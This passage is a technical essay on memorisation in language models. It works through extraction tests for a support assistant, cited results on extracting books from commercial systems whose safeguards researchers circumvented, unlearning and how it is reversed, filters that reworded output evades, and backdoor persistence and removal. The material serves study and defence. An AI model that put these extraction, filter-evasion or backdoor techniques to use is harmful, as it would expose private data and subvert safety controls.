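This doesn't refute *Leak It*, because Luo and colleagues recorded only the most likely answer and so would have missed most identifiers that appear in one sample out of a hundred. The models and datasets were also different. A phone number is much harder to guess from a name than an email address is, and Pythia-6.9B still leaked 19 of the 200 phone numbers. But neither study shows how many of the 83 documents the model had memorised. To find out, somebody would have to run Maricato's test, with all 32 samples, on similar documents that Pythia had never seen.

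Luo and colleagues did not study fine-tuning, which is the internet provider's main concern. Fine-tuning may repeat a small dataset several times. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, fine-tuned models readily leaked made-up drug names that nobody could have guessed.

### A test for the support assistant

The provider should choose its test records before fine-tuning. It could pick 1,000 customers at random and another 1,000 whose details appear in ten or more messages, then keep half of each group out of the training data. Testing the model on the held-out customers shows how often it guesses correctly, the comparison missing from *Leak It*.

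The detector has replaced most of the details in the training conversations, but the provider should test the model for those customers' details too, in case the detector missed some mentions. The original conversations show where each detail appeared and what came before it.

The provider also plants canaries before training. For example, it could invent 60 customers with random codes, which must not match any real account. Putting 20 of the codes in one conversation each, 20 in four each and 20 in sixteen each would add 420 conversations to the 200,000. The provider should add half of them before the detector runs, to test the whole procedure, and half afterwards, to measure what the model memorises when the detector misses something. Because test results apply only to the tested weights, the provider should release the model trained with the canaries rather than train a new one without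 them.

After fine-tuning, the provider prompts the model with the original preceding text for each of the 2,000 customers and takes 32 samples. It takes another 32 per customer with a prompt that gives only the customer's name. For the 1,000 customers in the training data, it also repeats the first test with mismatched prefixes. Maricato estimates that a set of 32 short samples costs about two cents at commercial prices, so all 5,000 sets would cost about $100. A program can check every answer against the customer database and also look for details of customers the prompt did not mention.

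The provider should then repeat a sample of the prompts on the downloaded model, which was not trained on the conversations. Anything both models produce is either a guess or something learned from the original training data.

Customers may write in languages other than English, so a test in English alone could miss leaks. For *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) translated English web text that came before email addresses, phone numbers and Twitter handles into French, German, Italian and Spanish. Models leaked some of the same details after the translations as after the English text, and models that were better at several languages did so more often. They leaked far fewer of these details when the researchers paraphrased the text, even in English. The provider should therefore translate its prompts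 closely rather than paraphrase them.

Suppose the results for the original preceding text, after removing anything that also appeared with a mismatched prefix, look like this:

| Group (500 customers in each cell) | In the training data | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 3 leaked | 2 leaked |
| Details in ten or more messages | 31 leaked | 4 leaked |

The model shows no sign of having memorised the random customers' details, because it did about as well on people it had never seen. It does show clear signs of having memorised the details of customers whose data was repeated. An overall rate of 3.4% would describe neither group, so the report should give a rate for each, along with the worst individual cases. If one woman's address appeared in 29 of her 32 samples, anyone who asks the right question will almost certainly get it, even if the average is low.

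Even if none of the 500 random customers' details had leaked, the provider could say with 95% confidence only that the rate was below 0.6%. If the conversations came from 80,000 customers, the details of up to 480 people could still leak. The provider should also set a separate release criterion for this test in advance, because its limit of no leaks in 3,000 tests was for ordinary questions, and these prompts are much more likely to cause a leak.

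### Extraction from released models

Researchers have extracted training text from commercial systems since at least 2023, when Nasr and colleagues extracted it from the version of ChatGPT then in use. They had no access to OpenAI's training data, so they compared the output with a large collection of text that the company had probably used, and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters.

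In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models for memorisation of 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised any part of most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and could reproduce it from the first few words.

Ahmed and colleagues asked whether the safeguards in commercial systems prevent this. In August and September 2025, they tested four systems that were then on sale. They counted only passages that matched the book almost exactly for at least 100 words. These are the results for the same Harry Potter book:

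| Model | Share of the book extracted | Cost of the main extraction run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The researchers had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1 but not those of the other two models. As a control, they tried a novel published after all four models had finished training, and extracted none of it. They adjusted the settings separately for each model, so the table is not a ranking. Harry Potter was an extreme case, and most of their experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book.

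Image models can also reproduce training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), another team led by Carlini generated 500 pictures for each of the 350,000 most repeated images in Stable Diffusion's training data. They found near-copies of only about 100 of those images, or about 0.03%, even though repeated images were the most likely to be reproduced.

A dispute from 2026 shows how much the definition of a match can affect the result. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning can make models reproduce book text they previously withheld, and that some models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. The paper counts a word as reproduced if it was part of a match of at least five words in any of 100 samples for each passage.

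Cooper objects that a five-word match is far too short, and that the prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages. A capable model could produce many such matches by rearranging the names and phrases in a summary. The researchers did not run the right control, which would be to repeat the whole procedure on books published after the models' training. In one of their comparisons, a model fine-tuned on artificial stories still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*.

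A later version of the paper gives the lengths of the matches. When the researchers fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, the average score was 48.5%, but only 5.6% of the matched words, or less than 3% of the average book, were in runs of 50 words or more. The claim is much stronger for a few titles. For *Coraline*, GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of the book in runs of that length, which neither coincidence nor a summary could plausibly explain. The later version also includes two controls for chance matches, but they use unrelated books, so they do not show how much of the matching text came from the summaries.

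### Why the definition matters in law

EU data protection law does not cover anonymous data, so a developer needs to know whether its model counts as anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training data or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators decide case by case and must consider all the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use.

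The internet provider would therefore need evidence from deliberate extraction attempts, such as the test with original prefixes, in addition to three thousand ordinary questions without a leak. If regulators decided that the assistant was not anonymous, the provider's duties would cover both the weights and the conversations, and a customer who asked the provider to delete her data could have a claim concerning the model itself.

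Courts have disagreed about whether a model's weights can contain a copy under copyright law. GEMA, a German organisation that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that both the lyrics memorised in the model and those in ChatGPT's answers could be infringing copies. Ahmed and colleagues reported in January 2026 that the case was under appeal. If the ruling stands, a developer could infringe copyright by storing a text in a model's weights, even if output filters always block it.

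In the same month, the High Court in London reached a different conclusion about the image model Stable Diffusion. Liu and colleagues explain that Getty Images lost its claim over copies in the model because the court found that the model "does not itself store the data on which it was trained". They think evidence of stored copies might have changed the outcome.

Two American courts found in 2025 that training on books can be fair use, which is copying that the law permits without the owner's consent. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the authors who sued had not shown in either case that the model could reproduce substantial parts of their books. Both better measurements and bad ones could therefore affect later cases. Cooper published the criticism of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* because current and prospective plaintiffs had been asking about using the paper as evidence.

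## What to do when a check fails

If the internet provider's model fails a release criterion, the company can try to remove the fault from the weights or keep it from reaching users. Its options depend largely on whether it has the data that caused the fault and can afford to retrain the model.

### Remedies from most to least thorough

The remedies below are ordered by how much of the fault each removes from the weights, not by how well each protects customers. Withholding a model, for example, protects customers completely but leaves the fault in the weights.

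| Remedy | Main cost | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the data and retrain | A full training run and a new round of tests | Bad items the search missed; faults in the starting weights |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | The training done since then | Everything the model learned before the checkpoint |
| Train further on clean data | A short training run | Often most of a backdoor |
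| Unlearning (training meant to erase chosen knowledge) | A short training run and some loss of ability | Traces that other questions or further training can bring back |
| Block outputs | A check on every answer | The weights as they were, and near copies in the answers |
| Restrict access | Fewer users or functions | The whole fault, for anyone who still has access |
| Do not release | The product | The whole fault, inside the company |

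Retraining is practical for the provider's own fine-tuning but not for pretraining. A common estimate is that training takes 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Suppose the model has 7 billion parameters and the 200,000 conversations average 500 tokens each. One pass through them takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or roughly three hours on a processor that performs 400 trillion operations a second. Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens, the size of FineWeb, would take that processor about 50 years. *LACUNA* (2026), which presents a test for unlearning methods, describes filtering out personal data and retraining as the most straightforward remedy, but infeasible given the cost of training current large models.

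Even a retrained model can leak the removed data if somebody still has the old model. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu (2025) extracted removed data by using the differences between the models from before and after the removal. In some cases this doubled the extraction success rate. The provider should therefore delete the old model, including backups, once it is no longer needed for investigation.

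Returning to an earlier checkpoint works best if the bad data arrived late and all at once, for example in last month's conversations. It works badly if the training program shuffled the data. If thirty messages contain a customer's address, a checkpoint from a tenth of the way through training has only a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of predating all of them. With 250 planted conversations, the first would come on average after 0.4% of training.

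The weaker remedies are still useful as temporary measures. Support staff can already look up customers' phone numbers, so a model that leaks them does less harm as an internal tool than on a public website. If the model may have a backdoor, disconnecting it from the booking software limits what an attacker could do.

### Tracing the items responsible

Before retraining, the provider has to find the items that caused the fault. For memorised data, a text search is usually enough. The provider can then use the ledger it began when collecting the conversations to look up each item's source account and processing steps.

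A search is less useful for a behaviour such as promising free months, because the responsible conversations may have no wording in common. Influence estimates are an attempt to calculate how much each training example contributed to an answer. The direct way would be to retrain the model without one example at a time, but with 200,000 conversations at three hours each, this would take 68 years on one processor. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, describe the usual approximation. The influence of a training example z on an answer q is:

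I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) and ∇L(q) are the gradients for the example and the answer. If they point in similar directions, training on z probably made q more likely. H is a table describing how the model's error curves around its final weights. It would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion parameters, so practical methods replace it with something much simpler.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested three of these methods on small models. They trained one model on all the data and another without any sentences that had a certain property, such as mentioning both Warsaw and Poland. They kept only the questions that the full model got right and the other got wrong, so the removed sentences must have mattered. Then they measured what share of each method's ten highest-ranked sentences had the property. The best result was 86% for one grammatical pattern but only 35%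 for facts. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact.

Tracing a fault to training data does not seem much easier in larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters in which documents supporting a fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases. They also cite research in which an ordinary keyword search was better at finding supporting text than an influence method. The provider should therefore try a search first, even for a fault with no obvious wording to search for.

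Backdoors are especially hard to trace to individual training examples because the examples work as a group. If an attacker planted 500 conversations and 250 would have been enough, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so even a perfect calculation of each conversation's separate effect could give a value near zero.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed training examples or changed their weight. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single kind of method may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim. A developer in a dispute over whose data caused a fault should therefore report the results of every method it tried.

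The best check on a trace is to retrain without the suspected items. This took about 5,700 processor-hours in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, but the provider would need only about six. It could train one model without the 500 highest-ranked conversations and another without 500 random ones. If only the first model stops promising free months, the trace was probably right. The provider can also test the tracing method in advance on planted examples, as it did with the detectors and as *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) did.

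### Removing a backdoor

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known warning against relying on ordinary safety training. It showed that a planted behaviour can persist through such training. The models it tested are now old, but newer tests of clean fine-tuning also suggest that planted behaviours can survive. The gibberish backdoor described earlier did disappear in clean post-training, but the planted command and the length trigger did not.

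Researchers have since developed more targeted methods. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, assume that the tester already knows the trigger and has the weights. They record the model's average activations with and without the trigger. The difference gives a direction b, scaled to length 1, that represents the backdoor inside the model. The simplest edit to a layer's output weights W is:

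W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

After this edit, the layer can no longer add anything in the direction b. However, b overlapped with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests, so the edit also weakened refusals. For one backdoor, the edit raised the share of harmful responses by 14 percentage points. The NEEDLE method adjusts the edit to preserve four refusal directions, which reduced the increase to 6 points.

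They compared NEEDLE with other methods on six backdoors in each of two models with 4 billion parameters. The average attack success rates were:

| Treatment | Needs the trigger | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| CROW, which trains neighbouring layers to behave more alike | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuning on good answers to triggered prompts | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
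| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

In achieving its result on Gemma 3, CROW reduced the model's measured ability by about 15%. NEEDLE reduced measured ability by less than 1% on average. It was least effective against a backdoor that made the model refuse ordinary requests, which still worked 15.5% of the time in Qwen3. This is understandable because NEEDLE is designed to preserve refusals, and the planted behaviour was itself a refusal.

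*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to weaken a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The researchers found that backdoors with the same purpose change a model's activations in similar ways, even if their triggers differ. The defender plants a second backdoor with the same purpose and a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. This also weakens the original backdoor.

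The method reduced attack success rates on Llama 3.1 8B with backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests. The rate fell from 84% to 1% when the trigger was a random string, and from 93% to 7% when it was Shakespearean style. Ordinary safety fine-tuning lowered these rates only to 58% and 88%, respectively. Each rate comes from only 99 prompts, so the true rate behind the 1% could plausibly be nearly 5%. The method also lowered Mistral 7B's quality score from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10.

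The tester still has to know what the backdoor does. Using a dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues also did not test the method against backdoors designed to resist it. The backdoor's location in the model matters too. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that backdoors in the embedding layer, where the model first turns each token into numbers, resisted the removal methods tested.

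### Unlearning memorised data

Most unlearning methods reverse ordinary training. The developer collects the items to forget and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts them worse, using other examples to preserve its general ability. This takes far less computation than pretraining, which makes it attractive for data the model memorised at that stage, but it is harder to confirm that the data has gone.

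Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, trained a model on the birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 invented people, then made it unlearn some of them. One unlearned model usually produced nonsense when asked for a forgotten postcode. The unlearning had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the model's rankings, so the researchers could recover up to 97% of the forgotten postcodes by choosing the least likely letter or digit at each step. This attack requires access to the model's probabilities, so it is a greater danger for published weights than for a chatbot on a website.

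*PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 unlearning methods on personal details from the Enron emails and on invented biographies. The researchers tried to recover the details through direct questions, examples in the prompt and further fine-tuning. Most methods mainly changed the model's last layers and left enough information in the middle layers for fine-tuning to recover details. Training the model to give a substitute answer, such as "I don't know", generally resisted these attempts less well than training it only to stop giving the original answer. With the researchers' own two improvements, fine-tuning still recovered 30% and 32% of the details.

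Further training is the hardest test of unlearning. An attacker can fine-tune the model on some of the forgotten items and check whether others return. If they do, the new training data cannot be the source. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites results from 2024 in which recovery exceeded 88%, and other work in which harmless fine-tuning on an unrelated task undid the unlearning. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) reports that training on related data weakens unlearning more than training on unrelated data.

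Newer methods have not clearly solved this. *BLADE* (2026) describes one that scored very well on a standard test but got worse after one more pass through the forgotten data. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for a model that processes images and text. After further training on 20% of the forgotten data, the model's accuracy on forgotten questions rose only from 29.3% to 30.6%. However, the researchers were testing their own method, and the test covered visual knowledge, not phone numbers.

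Changing the question can also recover unlearned data without further training. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) asked each question in nine other wordings, sometimes after unrelated questions, and counted a fact as remembered if any answer was right. This raised measured recall by 6–28% across unlearning methods. Recall also rose by 17% for the model before unlearning, so part of the increase comes from having more attempts. For privacy, though, one correct answer is enough to cause harm. *Leak@k* (2025) similarly argues for sampling many answers to each question, because most evaluations of unlearning check only the most likely one.

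### Blocking outputs

A filter that blocks exact matches is simple to build but easy to get around. If it blocks the phone number "07700 900123", it will miss "07700-900-123" and the same number written in words. Removing spaces and punctuation first catches the hyphenated version but not the words, and a user could also ask for the digits in reverse. Long passages have the same problem. If a filter blocks any copied run of 50 words, a model that changes one word in every 40 will get past it with 97.5% of the text intact. Ippolito and colleagues warned in 2022 that preventing word-for-word output gives a false sense of privacy.

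The provider can do better by checking who each detail belongs to. Its filter could allow a phone number only if it is in the logged-in customer's account, is one of the company's own numbers or appeared earlier in the customer's messages. The provider then doesn't need a list of every number to block, although the filter still has to recognise phone numbers.

Like filters, some unlearning methods leave the weights unchanged, because they alter only the prompt or the way output words are selected. Hu and colleagues point out that anyone with the weights can then recover the original information immediately.

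A remedy from November 2026 works inside the model but has the same weakness. El Zein, Kumar and Henderson (2026), in *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs*, inserted a layer just before the step that chooses the next token. They trained only this layer, which compresses the model's activations and adds noise during training, so that less of the exact wording gets through. They counted the book passages that the model had at least a 0.1% chance of continuing word for word. In Llama 3.1 8B, the number for *Animal Farm* fell from 1,506 to 106.

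An ordinary extra layer without compression had already reduced that number to 502, so compression accounted for only part of the improvement. For *Crime and Punishment*, the number fell much less, from 1,432 to 957. Accuracy on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, dropped from 64.0% to 59.8%, about the same as with the ordinary layer. The text is still in the original weights, and anyone who has them can remove the extra layer. El Zein and colleagues tested only books, so the method's effect on short personal details is unknown.

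### A customer's phone number

Suppose the extraction test produces one customer's phone number in 11 of 32 samples. The downloaded model never produces it, and neither does the fine-tuned model when given mismatched prefixes. The number has no obvious source in the prompt, so the fine-tuned model has almost certainly memorised it.

The provider postpones the release and searches its original conversations for the phone number, converting number words to digits and ignoring all other characters. It finds the number in 14 messages. The detector had replaced it in nine but missed it in five, where the customer had split it across two lines. Other customers probably split their numbers too, so the provider corrects the detector rather than only deleting those five messages. It then runs the detector again on all 200,000 conversations and finds another 260 missed numbers.

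It then fine-tunes the downloaded model again on the cleaned conversations. Starting from the leaking model would save little and could leave traces of the number. The new run takes about three hours, so the provider has no reason to accept the uncertainty of unlearning. (If data like this were harder to find, differential privacy would be another option for the new run.)

The provider repeats the whole extraction test, because removing some people's details can expose other people's. It also takes 300 samples using the prompt for the original customer. If her number appears in none of them, the chance that the model produces it from that prompt is below 1%, at 95% confidence. Finally, the provider repeats the other release tests and deletes the old weights.

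The repair works because the number came from data that the provider holds and can search. If the downloaded model had also produced the number, the source could have been its pretraining data, in which case cleaning the conversations would not remove it.

### A trigger in the downloaded model

Suppose a scanner finds a string of characters that makes a downloaded model end its answers with a link to an unknown website. The provider first checks for a false alarm. It confirms that its file matches the publisher's checksum, then asks the model 200 ordinary questions, each with and without the string. The link appears in 188 answers with the string and in none without it.

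Retraining on cleaner conversations cannot remove the backdoor, because every fine-tuning run would start from weights that already contain it. The provider does not have the pretraining data, so it cannot search for the cause. It may not have an earlier checkpoint either, and one supplied by the publisher could also contain the backdoor. Pretraining a replacement would cost nearly $900,000 at $2 per processor-hour, not including collecting and checking the data.

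The provider knows the trigger, so it could use NEEDLE. If the edit reduced the attack success rate to 5% and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried the trigger 20 times would still have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). More importantly, the edit targets only one trigger. Whoever planted it may have planted others with a different purpose, and the provider has no way of listing them.

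Switching to a base model from a different lineage is therefore usually better. The provider can reuse its cleaned conversations, so the extra work is mainly a few hours of fine-tuning and a full round of new tests. The provider should also report the string and its test results to the original model's publisher and to the site that hosts the weights, because other companies may be using the same file.

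If no other model is good enough, the provider could edit the weights, block links to unknown websites and offer the assistant only to its own staff, without the booking tool. It should not put that model on its public website.
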